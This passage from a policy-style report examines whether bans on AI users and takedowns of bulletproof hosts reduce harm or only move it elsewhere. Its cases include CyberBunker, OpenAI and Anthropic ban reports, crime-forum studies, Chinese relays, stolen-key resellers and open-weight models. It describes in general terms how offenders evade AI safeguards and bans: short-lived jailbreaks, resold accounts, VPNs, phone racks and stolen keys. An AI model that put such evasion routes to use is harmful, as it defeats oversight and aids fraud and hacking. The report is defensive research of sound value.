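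Blocklists are a poor way to fill this gap. In 2017, none of the lists the researchers checked flagged more than about 4% of the website names at MaxiDed's addresses. *Developing Security Reputation Metrics for Hosting Providers* (Noroozian, Korczyński and colleagues, 2015) compared eight sources of abuse reports and found that 93% of the domain and address pairs appeared in only one. After a takedown, a fall in reports from one source could mean that criminals had stopped, or that they had moved to servers the source didn't cover.

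### CyberBunker

Some bulletproof hosts still owned their buildings and machines. From 2013, CyberBunker operated from a former NATO bunker in Germany and promised to keep its customers online "no matter what". In September 2019, 600 police officers seized the site. Prosecutors alleged that its customers included Flugsvamp, a market that handled about 90% of Sweden's online drug trade.

In *CyberBunker 2.0*, Kopp, Strehle and Hohlfeld (2021) reconstructed part of CyberBunker's business from domain records and internet traffic. They found 1,159 domains at its addresses between 2016 and the raid, nearly 70% of them hosted on 18 addresses. They recovered pages from 468 domains. The largest group, 152, were blogs, many with automatically generated text to attract visitors. Another 112 were parked domains with no real content, and 33 were drug sites. A domain count is therefore a poor measure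 of harm, since one busy drug market can do more harm than hundreds of empty pages.

The CyberBunker traffic data cover six weeks in June and July 2019. They include scans of more than 22 million addresses for vulnerable routers, and unusual patterns that may have come from botnet control servers. After the raid, an investigation of the address space confirmed that CyberBunker had hosted control servers for several botnets. But the data end about two months before the raid, so they can't show where customers went.

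Some bulletproof hosts keep changing the networks that connect them to the internet because those networks drop them after complaints. This is a common warning sign, but CyberBunker kept the same connections for years, so a detection system that looked for such changes would have missed it. The networks connecting CyberBunker could have cut it off, as McColo's did, but they apparently continued to serve it until police arrived.

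### Sanctions and new company names

Governments have also used sanctions, which forbid people and companies under their authority to do business with a host. Police don't need to reach the host's servers, but sanctions work only if lawful suppliers recognise the customer they must refuse, so a host can respond by changing its name.

After the European Union sanctioned Stark Industries Solutions in May 2025, the business continued as WorkTitans and THE.Hosting on the same servers, according to NameOcean's *When a Rebrand Isn't Enough*. Centripetal's *Insights into the Persistence and Resilience of Bulletproof Hosting* also describes evasive changes to Stark's infrastructure around that time. Dutch financial investigators raided the operation on 22 May 2026. If these accounts are right, the sanctions mostly changed the name under which customers rented servers, and serious disruption came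 only a year later. *When a Rebrand Isn't Enough* describes the raids as the end of the operation, but a raid alone can't establish that, since operators can rebuild, as Lumma's did within weeks of losing their domains.

Sanctions can make renaming harder by also covering the people behind a host. Breached Company's *The Bulletproof Fortress* reports that the sanctions on another host, Media Land, named executives and sister companies. A supplier can more easily recognise a new company if it has the same director, although the host can appoint someone else. The list of names does not show whether Media Land lost servers or customers.

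In November 2025, nine agencies from six countries published *Bulletproof Defense* (CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, 2025), which advises internet providers and network defenders. NCSC New Zealand's copy (2025) says that bulletproof hosts increasingly resell infrastructure leased or stolen from lawful companies, which may be unaware of it. Alrwais and colleagues had described such resale eight years earlier. Sanctions on a host do little if its suppliers don't know they are dealing with it.

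### Hosts that serve AI models

An AI company could run a similar business by offering a model and ignoring complaints about its customers. It wouldn't need its own data centre, because it could rent servers from lawful cloud companies, load an open-weight model and sell access under its own name. Relays already resell access to other companies' models. If a cloud company closed the account, the seller could load the same model on another company's servers, and customers might notice only a short interruption.

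A seller who runs an AI model for criminals could be harder to find than an ordinary bulletproof host. Phishing pages and spam reach victims directly from the host's servers, so the victims' networks can record and block those servers' addresses. When a fraud group uses a model to write messages, it sends them through dating sites or e-mail. The victim never connects to the server that runs the model, so blocking that server would not directly protect anyone. A cloud company might notice heavy use of its processors, but lawful AI work looks much the same.

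Almost any rented server can host a phishing page, but a large model needs expensive specialised processors that fewer companies offer. A seller running such a model should therefore have fewer places to go than MaxiDed's merchants had, and lose more money with each closure. If a suitable server costs $2,000 a month, losing six days' rent costs the seller $400, compared with $7 for one of MaxiDed's typical $35-a-month virtual servers. A few cloud companies could raise the seller's costs considerably by checking their customers and sharing warnings.

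The advantage is smaller for smaller models. The romance fraud group may need only a small model, which can run on cheaper rented hardware or a good home computer. If the group runs it at home, no hosting company can cut it off.

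## What AI company reports and crime forums show about banned users

Outsiders have two main ways to learn what fraud groups do after an AI company bans them. The company may publish a report on the case, and other fraudsters may discuss their options on crime forums. Neither source was designed to measure displacement, and each misses a different part of it.

A model company can read what a user typed before the ban. After the ban, it can learn what the user is doing only if the user comes back, another company publishes a matching case, or the user's work appears in public. Even before the ban, the company may see only a small part of the user's activity. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) describes a Russian group that ran a fake think tank in Latin America. The group used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports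 to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see it create campaign material. When the group lost those accounts, it may have lost little more than help with writing its reports.

Forums have almost the opposite bias. Their posts cover many companies' models, but come mostly from people willing to talk in places that anyone can join. Sophos found forum sellers offering access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and buyers who needed help with basic setup. A professional scam centre has less reason to ask strangers for advice. Sellers also exaggerate, and someone with a profitable method may keep it secret.

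### Banned actors who returned or used several models

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company increasingly catches groups using more than one model. This is evidence of displacement only if a group started using the second model after the ban. A group that was already using both hasn't moved, although it may use the second model more once it loses the first.

| Actor | What else it used | Timing | Evidence of displacement |
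|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop News", a Russian influence operation | New ChatGPT accounts and other companies' video tools | Returned after a 2024 ban | Yes, to new accounts. Unclear for the video tools |
| "A2Z", an influence operation | Anthropic's Claude | Anthropic reported it in 2025, after OpenAI's 2024 ban | Probable, but nobody has published when it began using Claude |
| Two Iranian influence operations | Five more ChatGPT accounts | OpenAI reported them in February 2025, after acting against both operations in 2024 | Probable, unless the first bans missed these accounts |
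| A Chinese-language phishing group | Looked into using DeepSeek | Before the ban | No |
| "No Bell", a Russian operation aimed at Africa | Google's Gemini | Before the ban | No |
| A user linked to Chinese law enforcement | Unknown for the blocked task. Colleagues reportedly ran DeepSeek and Qwen | After a refusal but before the ban | Yes, but the refusal caused it |

Stop News is the clearest case of a banned group returning to ChatGPT. Its operators resumed producing articles and posts for the same fake news outlets in Africa and Britain. They also had ChatGPT write video scripts, and sometimes prompts for another company's video generator, so they used the second tool alongside ChatGPT rather than as a replacement. The operators made far fewer images than before, and the French agency VIGINUM also noticed a sharp fall after OpenAI and Meta exposed the operation. The ban may therefore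 have changed the group's methods without stopping it. Its YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI found no sign that the videos had spread further.

The A2Z case is the only one in these reports where two model companies' findings match. OpenAI recognised the actor because Anthropic had published enough detail about an operation it had disrupted. But two companies don't necessarily catch someone in the order that person started using their models, so A2Z may have had a Claude account all along.

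It is similarly unclear who ran the five Iranian accounts described in OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025). They could belong to people who returned after the earlier bans or to colleagues whom OpenAI had overlooked. The accounts produced only a small number of tweets and articles.

A refusal can also move activity elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The operators may have planned it themselves or used another model. The user's other reports mentioned experiments with locally run DeepSeek and Qwen models, but they don't establish that the operators used either to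 plan this campaign.

The refusal therefore didn't stop the campaign, though hardly anyone saw it. None of the YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views, and the user reported that social platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

In the phishing and No Bell cases, the actors considered or used a second model before they were banned, so this does not count as displacement. The phishing group had looked into using DeepSeek to find targets and write to them automatically, but OpenAI could not confirm that the group did so. No Bell's operator was already asking ChatGPT for image prompts to use in Gemini. Already knowing of an alternative should have made it easier for both actors to switch after the ban.

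OpenAI reports that scam centres "very often" try to restart after a disruption, usually with changes meant to avoid detection. It gives no figure for how many try or succeed. Users can also get around country-wide blocks. OpenAI does not allow access from China or Russia, but the Russian group in Latin America and the Chinese operators in OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) both got in through VPNs, which hide a user's location. The Chinese operators also planned backup Facebook accounts, and ways to stop Facebook from linking them, before they needed any.

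In these reports, every banned user who returned was caught again. A company can't tell a group that gave up from one that successfully moved to a rival. The cases show that displacement happens, but not how common it is.

### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

A larger collection of cases might give a rate. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

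Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement, which means moving between computers inside a network the attacker has already entered. About 80% of the actors had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

The 67% covers only accounts that Guru and colleagues chose because they had enough detail to classify, so it doesn't describe everyone Anthropic banned or cybercriminals in general. They don't give the total number of bans. Someone who asked a single suspicious question would probably have left too little detail to be included. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says sophisticated attackers may choose other companies or open models because Anthropic can monitor its own models. An attacker who switched before attracting attention would not appear in any company's ban figures.

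Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the actor's profile, how much the model had contributed, and the actual or possible damage. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. In Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Guru and colleagues treat this rise as consistent with AI making attackers more dangerous, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Bans could produce the same pattern if casual offenders gave up, as the less committed booter operators did, while committed ones opened new accounts.

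Neither publication reports how many of the 832 accounts belonged to people Anthropic had banned before, how many came back later, or how many also used another company's model. The study treats each account as one actor, so a person who returned under a new name could be counted twice. Anthropic could answer part of this on its own by publishing how many banned accounts it has linked to earlier bans.

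### What offenders say on forums

The best independent evidence comes from *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), which draws on a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from crime forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years. The researchers searched the archive for terms such as "GPT" and "Claude" and found 97,895 threads that began between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and December 2025.

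Software sorted these threads into topics to show how interest changed over time. Two researchers then closely analysed 3,203 threads: 300 drawn at random, 300 drawn from across the topics and 2,603 picked by a language model. The model's picks alone would have been misleading, because they were mostly long discussions of AI-written code and missed more common uses. One researcher read over 20,000 further discussions. The team later extended the data to 10 July 2026 and closely read another 575 threads.

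Criminal chatbots such as WormGPT attracted a lot of curiosity but little evident use. Sellers advertised them as models without safeguards. Forum users often asked for free access, but few described getting anything useful out of them. People who said they had built one admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and that anyone could get the same results elsewhere. Discussion of these tools had been declining since early 2024.

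Users turned instead to jailbreaks, prompts or other tricks that get a mainstream model to ignore its safeguards. These worked fairly well at first. After late 2024, users complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week, sometimes within days. Some switched to downloaded models, where a jailbreak keeps working because the model doesn't change. But they found these models slower and much less capable, and running them took a lot of computing power.

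For most tasks, forum users preferred mainstream products. ChatGPT was the most discussed throughout, and discussion of Claude rose quickly in early 2026. They mostly wanted help with ordinary programming, websites, translation and marketing text, which a chatbot has little reason to refuse. Beginners still struggled because they couldn't recognise or fix the model's mistakes. Romance fraudsters and people running large numbers of fake accounts benefited more from AI because they already relied on automation.

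Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards limit how far offenders can scale up AI misuse, even when individuals can get around them. A business that depends on jailbreaks has to keep finding new ones, even if a jailbreak that lasts a week may be enough for one curious person. They also point to forum users who charged for making fake nude images. Customers would have had less reason to pay if everyone could easily make the images themselves.

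This conclusion is plausible, but it rests on complaints and on the absence of a thriving trade in AI crime tools. The researchers couldn't compare the same offenders with and without safeguards. They argue that a major success would have led to guides, services and imitators on the forums, as earlier innovations did. That argument is stronger for methods people can sell than for those they would rather keep secret.

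Most of this evidence also concerns refusals, which block a request but leave the user with an account. The study has less evidence on bans. Hughes and colleagues found an active trade in resold accounts, as well as requests for services that help people evade bans, much like those once common for social media accounts. In 2026, users talked more about racks of mobile phones and connections routed through home internet lines, which help them get past checks on their devices. So some banned users try to return and are willing to pay for it. But the researchers did not count how many tried, and a request for help does not show that the user got back in.

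### Do criminals avoid the leading models?

The security company ReliaQuest described a different trend in *How Threat Actors Are Using AI in Real Attacks* (June 2026). Its chapter on forums, *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, reports a shift towards "uncensored" open-weight models, meaning versions with few or no safeguards. Offenders mentioned Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral. They accepted weaker performance because these models were predictable and private, and no company could end a session halfway through a job.

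Check Point Research (2026) had found similar advice in the spring, when forum users recommended running open models locally to avoid monitoring. This is displacement caused by the prospect of a ban, and it can happen before anyone loses an account, so a company that counts only what banned users do next would miss it.

The disagreement with Hughes and colleagues is smaller than it first appears, because mainstream chatbots rarely refuse to fix a website or translate a message. An offender can use one for those tasks and keep an uncensored model for openly criminal requests. ReliaQuest's examples come largely from Russian-language dark-web forums, while the Cambridge archive also covers sites for video-game cheating and search-engine fraud. ReliaQuest doesn't say how many threads it read or how many favoured each kind of model, so its claim of a shift is harder to check.

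Some offenders still want to use the leading models. ReliaQuest found offenders looking for accounts that AI companies reserve for verified security professionals, which have fewer refusals and a lower risk of a ban. One seller raised prices repeatedly, citing high demand. Offenders who pay extra to stay with a leading model presumably think an open model would not work as well.

Both studies find that safeguards are useful even when offenders can get around them. ReliaQuest argues that pushing criminals onto weaker models lowers the quality of their work. In the formula for harm removed, q would then fall even if s stayed close to 1. If every offender moved but each act did 20% less harm, total harm would still fall by 20%. However, neither study measured q, and offenders may do more harm with a weaker model that has no safeguards than with a better one that often refuses.

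Forums may also be becoming a less reliable guide to criminal use of AI. The security company Flashpoint reports that criminals now run customised models on their own systems and no longer need to discuss or buy them in public. If so, a decline in forum posts about AI could mean either that offenders have lost interest in it or that they have succeeded in using it. According to SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026), Flashpoint found criminal AI toolkits in more than 22 million posts from the first half of 2026. That is far more activity than the Cambridge study suggests, but one advert repeated across thousands of channels would count as thousands of posts. Flashpoint also sells protection against such threats.

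AI has improved quickly since both forum studies ended, so some of their findings may no longer hold. Hughes and colleagues found almost no market for agents that could run parts of a criminal business, but they thought new criminal markets would probably emerge once ordinary companies were using such agents widely. The finding that downloaded models were low quality may not last either. Open models become better substitutes as they improve, so an offender who would have lost a lot of capability from a ban in 2025 may lose much less now. The leading models have improved too, which preserves some of the gap.

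The reasons offenders gave for their choices should remain true for longer. They wanted something cheap and reliable that would not report them, and most were not trying to use the most advanced model.

### Matching banned users across companies

None of these sources gives the number of banned users who appear at another company. OpenAI already shares technical details of the accounts it bans with industry partners, and a tip from Meta led it to No Bell. These exchanges help investigators catch particular groups, but they don't measure how often banned users move to another company.

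To get a rate, companies would have to compare their lists of banned and active users. They can't simply swap these lists, which contain private details of lawful customers and of people banned by mistake. A cryptographic method called private set intersection could let them compare the lists without swapping them. Each company scrambles its users' identifiers, such as phone numbers and payment card numbers, with a secret key, and the other company then scrambles them again with its own key. The order doesn't affect the result, so a phone number on both lists ends up as the same code. The companies can then count the matches without revealing the rest of their lists to each other.

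A raw count of matches would still overstate displacement. Suppose company A bans 1,000 people, and 350 of them have accounts with company B three months later. If 200 already had those accounts before the ban, only 150 are new. Suppose 50 of 1,000 similar users whom company A has not yet banned also open accounts with company B over the same three months. The ban explains about 100 of the new accounts, so it moved roughly 10% of the banned users to company B, not 35%.

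The comparison group is the hardest part to get right. Delaying bans to create one would leave victims exposed. But companies may already have users who are waiting for a human decision after an automatic warning, and those users could serve as a comparison for a few weeks. They would have to resemble the banned users closely, and they won't if reviewers deal with the most dangerous cases first, because the people left waiting will be less determined to move to another provider.

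Account counts also don't measure how much people use a service. The 200 people who already had accounts with company B might double their activity there after the ban. A sound study would record when each person first used each service, and how much and for what purpose they used it in the months before and after the ban. It would separate bans from refusals and note which models were available at the time. It would need to run for at least several months to catch groups that are slow to find a substitute.

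Careful offenders would avoid a match by using a new phone and a stolen card, so the result would undercount them. Shared devices and internet addresses could also create false matches. Investigators could check a sample by hand for the same scripts, targets or websites, much as OpenAI connected the A2Z cases.

Downloaded models are a bigger gap, because no model company has a list of their users. Some evidence might come from offenders' own computers. Researchers at Cisco Talos have collected logs of prompts that attackers left behind while using Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Such logs can cover several companies' tools on one machine, and dated entries could show whether an attacker began using a second tool before or after use of the first ended. But attackers who leave logs behind by mistake may not be typical.

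The study would also need to measure harm using data from outside the AI companies. For the romance fraud group, it could count how many of the group's messages dating-site users report and how much money victims lose. It would have to separate the ban's effect from other influences on fraud. Some fraudsters said on the Cambridge forums that they were losing potential victims to romantic chatbots, so victims' losses could fall after a ban even if the ban had no effect.

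## Resold access, stolen keys and open-weight alternatives

A user shut out of a leading model can open an account with a rival company, but can also buy resold access through a relay, use a key stolen from a paying customer, or switch to an open-weight model. Some relays run on stolen keys, and relays rarely reveal where their access comes from.

### The relay trade

Most of what outsiders know about relays comes from China, where OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models. People there call relays "transfer stations". *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) describes a trade in four layers. Merchants supply accounts and payment cards. Other businesses combine dozens or hundreds of accounts into a pool. Relays sell access to the pool under their own brands, with billing and customer support. Programmers and small companies buy that access.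 One operator often runs both the pool and the relay.

Closing accounts does little damage to a trade organised like this. Qian (2026) reports in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that almost nobody runs the whole chain, so when Anthropic bans an account, the merchants and customers remain and a replacement account can be running within hours. That would be about as fast as the booters that came back after police seized their domains, though Qian's evidence comes partly from informal conversations and none of it from timed closures. Pools also hold accounts on other companies' products built on leading models, so a relay that loses its accounts with the developer may still reach the model through one of those products.

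Qian found relays charging about one yuan for a dollar's worth of usage, and puts the usual discount at 70 to 90%. Lenhard compared 49 relays in June 2026 and found a median discount of 97.8% at the cheapest. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic usage for 425 yuan, or about $60. Some of this access comes from fraud. Relays may also serve a cheaper model than advertised, overstate usage, or sell records of customers' requests, although Qian could not verify how common such sales are.

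A banned user who moves to a relay may therefore pay less than before. If so, any deterrent has to come from poor quality, interruptions or the risk of dealing with strangers.

### How many relays there are and who uses them

The security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days of scanning data and later raised its total to more than 80,000. *Team Cymru unmasks shady Chinese proxy network* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports the earlier count as 10,000, and *80,000 relay servers help users in China...* (Markovic, 2026) reports the later one. Neither total gives the number of businesses, because one operator can run many servers and anyone can install the free software for private use. The larger total may also include servers that have since closed.

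The 10,867 relays were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company hosted more than about 11% of them. Disconnecting a single company therefore could not reduce relays as much as disconnecting McColo reduced spam.

The customers' activity is harder to determine. In one cluster of 304 relays, Team Cymru saw connections from more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong, but it could not read any prompts. Seventeen relays sent Anthropic 58 times as much data as they received. Markovic reports that this could fit large-scale automated querying. It could also fit ordinary programming, since a coding agent may send a long file to the model and get back a few changed lines.

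Much of the other evidence points to ordinary users. Qian describes students, professors, programmers and hobbyists. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traces the market to high prices and regional restrictions. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found relays in the code behind 187 academic papers. The trade is also fairly open. In one Beijing office building, six of about 30 tenants sell access to American models, according to The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*.

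Some customers have other purposes. SOCRadar, a security company, notes that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, named two relay programs as tools of a hacking group that Mandiant tracks. In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese AI companies of collecting the outputs of American models on a huge scale to train their own, a practice called distillation. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026) describes relays as one of several routes the companies used. None of these sources gives the share of relay customers who are fraudsters, hackers or distillers, and students may well outnumber all of them.

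The relay trade is therefore strong evidence that people can get around a regional ban, but much weaker evidence about people banned for misuse. A programmer in Shanghai who uses a relay would probably use the official service if it were available, and has less reason than a misuser to fear an investigation. This ordinary demand still helps misusers, because it keeps thousands of relays in business and their prices low.

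### What relay customers get for their money

Zhang and colleagues tested three popular relays between September and December 2025. For each of eight models, they sent the same questions to every relay and to the official service, covering 24 combinations of relay and model. They also used a fingerprinting method to infer which model was answering from the way it responded. In a trial on models whose identity they knew, the method was right 96% of the time.

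Eleven of the 24 combinations failed the identity check. Some apparently served a much cheaper model, but in others the fingerprint matched a newer or larger model from the same family, which would matter little to a customer. The fingerprints may also be less reliable in real-world use. Two relays' "GPT-5" matched a small open model but scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test, where a model that small should have done far worse.

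The accuracy tests are more convincing. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through each of the three relays. The fingerprints suggested it was the right model, so Zhang and colleagues suspect that the relays had limited how long it could reason to save money. The other two models tested on medicine lost less accuracy, and one relay nearly matched the official services in science and mathematics. Higher prices did not reliably bring better answers, though 24 combinations are too few to rule out a modest link.

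Relays did not consistently make models more likely to help with harmful requests either. With the most effective of four jailbreaks, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness on one set of requests through the official service, and between 0.67 and 0.68 through the relays. Someone who switches to a relay after the developer closes their account might therefore get less help with harmful requests than they did before.

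These losses would matter most to someone who needs the model to reason through a long attack and can't easily tell whether the task or the relay caused a failure.

Four of the 17 relays that Zhang and colleagues identified had closed by the time they wrote up the study, and individuals who gave no clear identity ran 15 of the 17. In June 2026, China's security ministry warned programmers that relays could leak or trade their data, according to *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026).

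Payments can expose customers too. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 relays and found that 40% accepted cryptocurrency. Relays also take WeChat and Alipay, which normally link a payment to a real name. A relay's operator might sell or surrender those records, which is a much greater worry for a fraudster than for a student.

### Stolen keys and the Jet Night service

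A stolen key usually gives access to the real model, and the key's owner is billed for the use. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes cases from several countries and industries. Thieves use the access themselves or pass it to resellers, which combine many keys behind a single service. One reseller, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use (David, *LLMjacking*, 2026). Google believes Jet Night's access comes from stolen keys.

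Victims' bills far exceed what the resellers charge. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports that a service charging about $60 a month moved almost $1 million of costs onto one company. The service would need about 16,700 monthly subscriptions to cover that itself. In one case, which may be a separate incident, attackers made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, or at least 17 a second. Some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a day, and Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, quotes Google as saying that the total at some organisations reached $1 million before anyone revoked the access.

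Revoking a stolen key ends the theft at once, but the owner has to notice the theft first. Unit 42 points out that many companies bill in cycles and set no limit on usage, so a victim may learn of the theft only after a huge amount of use. Because a reseller holds many keys, its customers may see little interruption when one stops working.

Thieves are looking for more AI access to steal. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a campaign to find exposed AI systems and sell access to them. Decoy systems recorded 35,000 attack sessions from the campaign between December 2025 and January 2026. That figure measures attempts on decoys, not how many keys thieves obtained.

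When a banned user moves to a stolen key, the key's owner is harmed too, because they are billed for the usage. Generating 600 romance messages a day would add little to that bill. But suppose a hacker who caused $1,000 of damage a day is banned, continues at 60% of that rate with a stolen key, and runs agents that cost the key's owner $500 a day. The total damage is then $1,100 a day ($600 from the hacking and $500 in charges), slightly more than before the ban.

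### The case against Storm-2139

Microsoft has sued a group it calls Storm-2139, which sold this kind of access. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* accuses four named people and several unnamed ones of abusing its Azure OpenAI Service, which provides OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. The alleged output included sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025, Microsoft said the seizure and the publication of the court papers had turned members against one another. Some wrote to the company's lawyers to blame other members, while others posted the lawyers' personal details online. Something similar happened to Lumma after someone published its operators' alleged identities.

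Quarrels among the sellers don't show that their customers stopped making images, because customers could have bought access from another group or downloaded an image model. The wider trade continued after the case, and Muncaster describes the market for stolen access as maturing almost two years later.

### Open-weight models in cybercrime

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using software frameworks, originally built for authorised security testing, in which AI agents search for and exploit weaknesses. A framework called Artex attracted the most attention. The NCSC said attackers combined such frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

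The agency's finding shows that substitutes are good enough for a lot of real crime. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and the tools made their attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper without giving them any capability that a typical attacker lacked. However, Martin's account doesn't separate open models from resellers or indicate that any of the attackers had been banned. Many may have started with an open model, in which case they were not displaced from another provider.

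The NCSC's word "capable" also contrasts with what Hughes and colleagues found on crime forums, where users complained that downloaded models were slow and much weaker. Open models have improved since many of those complaints. The recent attackers may also be more skilled than the average forum user, and a framework can offset some of a model's faults by retrying after each failure.

As of late 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones. The gap is wider for someone with cheap hardware, because the best open models are large and a home computer can run only small ones. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* describes a weaker option as useful for phishing messages and simple malware, but less useful for attacks that require the AI to complete many steps by itself.

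How much the gap between open and closed models hinders a banned user depends on whether the task requires a fixed level of capability. Once open models can write a convincing romance message, a fraud group loses almost nothing by switching to one, and further progress by closed models doesn't change this. The capability needed to find a flaw in well-defended software keeps rising, because the defenders can use the leading models too. An attacker whose model is several months behind will often look for flaws that somebody has already fixed.

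A gap of months also limits how long a ban can keep a particular ability out of reach. If open models were six months behind, an attacker who lost access to a leading model today could download an equally capable one in six months. The delay would still help if software companies used it to fix the flaws that the model can find.

### The three routes compared

| | Relay | Stolen key | Open-weight model |
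|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Often 70 to 98% below the official price | About $60 a month at Jet Night, while victims pay for the usage | Nothing for the model, but hardware or a rented server costs money |
| Quality | Ranges from the real model to a much weaker one | Usually the real model, though a reseller could substitute another | Some months behind, and further behind on cheap hardware |
| Reliability | Relays close without warning, but new ones appear quickly | Ends when the owner revokes the key, unless a reseller has others | No model company can cut it off, though a hosting company can |
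| Exposure to police | The operator can read every message, and payments may reveal a name | The victim has a large bill and a good reason to report it | No model company sees the messages, but a host or a seized computer may hold evidence |

Users don't have to set up a server to run an open-weight model, because many lawful companies sell access to such models and charge by usage. These companies can also ban customers, but several of them often offer the same model.

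The romance fraud group would probably choose an open model, because it would lose little quality and keep its messages private. A hacker who needs the best available reasoning has more reason to put up with a relay or a stolen key. Chainalysis found that payments to relays from suspected Chinese-linked wallets rise in the days after American companies release new models. It cannot confirm the cause, but the pattern suggests that some customers want the newest model.

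### When a weaker model leads to more attacks

A weaker model succeeds less often, but it may be so cheap to run that an attacker can try many more times. Suppose an attacker spends $2,000 a month on AI to break into companies. With a leading model, each attempt costs $20 and succeeds 5% of the time, so the budget covers 100 attempts and produces an average of five break-ins. With an open-weight model, each attempt costs $5 and succeeds 2% of the time, so the same budget covers 400 attempts and produces an average of eight break-ins.

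| Situation | Attempts a month | Success rate | Break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model, before the ban | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Open model, same number of attempts | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| Open model, same budget | 400 | 2% | 8 |
| Open model, same budget, defenders block half the attempts | 200 | 2% | 4 |

With the same budget, the attacker makes four times as many attempts, and each does 40% as much harm on average. In the formula for harm removed, s is 4 and q is 0.4, so harm rises by 60%. The ban reduces harm only if the attacker makes fewer than 250 attempts.

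An attacker who gets eight break-ins from an open model and five from a leading one had no reason to wait for a ban before switching, unless they didn't know about the open model or were put off by the work of setting it up. In those cases, the ban caused the increase in break-ins. If the open model became cheap only after the ban, the attacker would probably have switched even without the ban.

A third possibility is that a new framework cut the cost of an attempt to $5 with either model. Without a ban, the attacker would then have made 400 attempts with the leading model and broken into 20 companies. In that case the ban prevented 12 break-ins, even though the monthly number rose from five to eight after it. The NCSC's marked rise in attacks might likewise have been larger without bans.

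More attempts also bring diminishing returns. The easiest targets run out, and the NCSC says today's frameworks are noisy and easy to detect. It warns that this may change if future frameworks are designed to be stealthy.

### Does the existence of substitutes make bans futile?

A single ban may do almost nothing to stop a well-organised user. The US agencies say that the Chinese AI companies spread their work across several providers and switched routes automatically when one was blocked. A user prepared like this loses perhaps a few seconds when a provider closes an account. Intezer describes accounts on leading models as cheap for attackers to replace.

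However, a ban is futile only if s × q is close to 1, which doesn't follow from the existence of substitutes. People have to find a substitute, trust it and get similar results from it. Booters that reopened within hours of a seizure still lost most of their visitors. The companies accused of distillation have engineers and large budgets, so they are a poor guide to what a small gang or a lone teenager would do.

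Relays and stolen keys also leave the developer some control, because requests that reach the real model still run on servers that the developer or its partners control. The developer can refuse a harmful request without knowing who sent it. Qian's argument that developers do not control how the model runs for a relay's customers therefore goes too far for these requests. The developer does lose the ability to connect one customer's requests and keep that person out, but only an open-weight model also removes its ability to refuse requests.

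The futility argument is therefore strongest for simple, profitable misuse such as romance fraud, because an open model can do nearly everything the fraudsters need. Closing an account is most likely to reduce harm when only the leading models can do the task, especially if the developer also refuses such requests.

Closing off one kind of access can also make later bans less effective. Regional restrictions created much of the demand for relays, and people banned for fraud or hacking can now use the same services. Lenhard suspects that stricter identity checks will likewise move the abuse elsewhere. Feldman (2026) argues in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* that the US government should pursue the resellers, who sell to both students and fraudsters.

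## Removing image-abuse models and sites

The closest thing to a direct test of displacement in AI is the removal of tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Companies and courts have publicly removed such models, sites and features. A model file has a fixed digital fingerprint, so researchers can recognise a copy uploaded elsewhere under another name. They can also count the many images and requests that people post on open forums. But these counts rarely show how many images people make. As *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) points out, people download the models and run them on their own machines, so the sharing sites have no record of use.

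### From model developers to nudify apps

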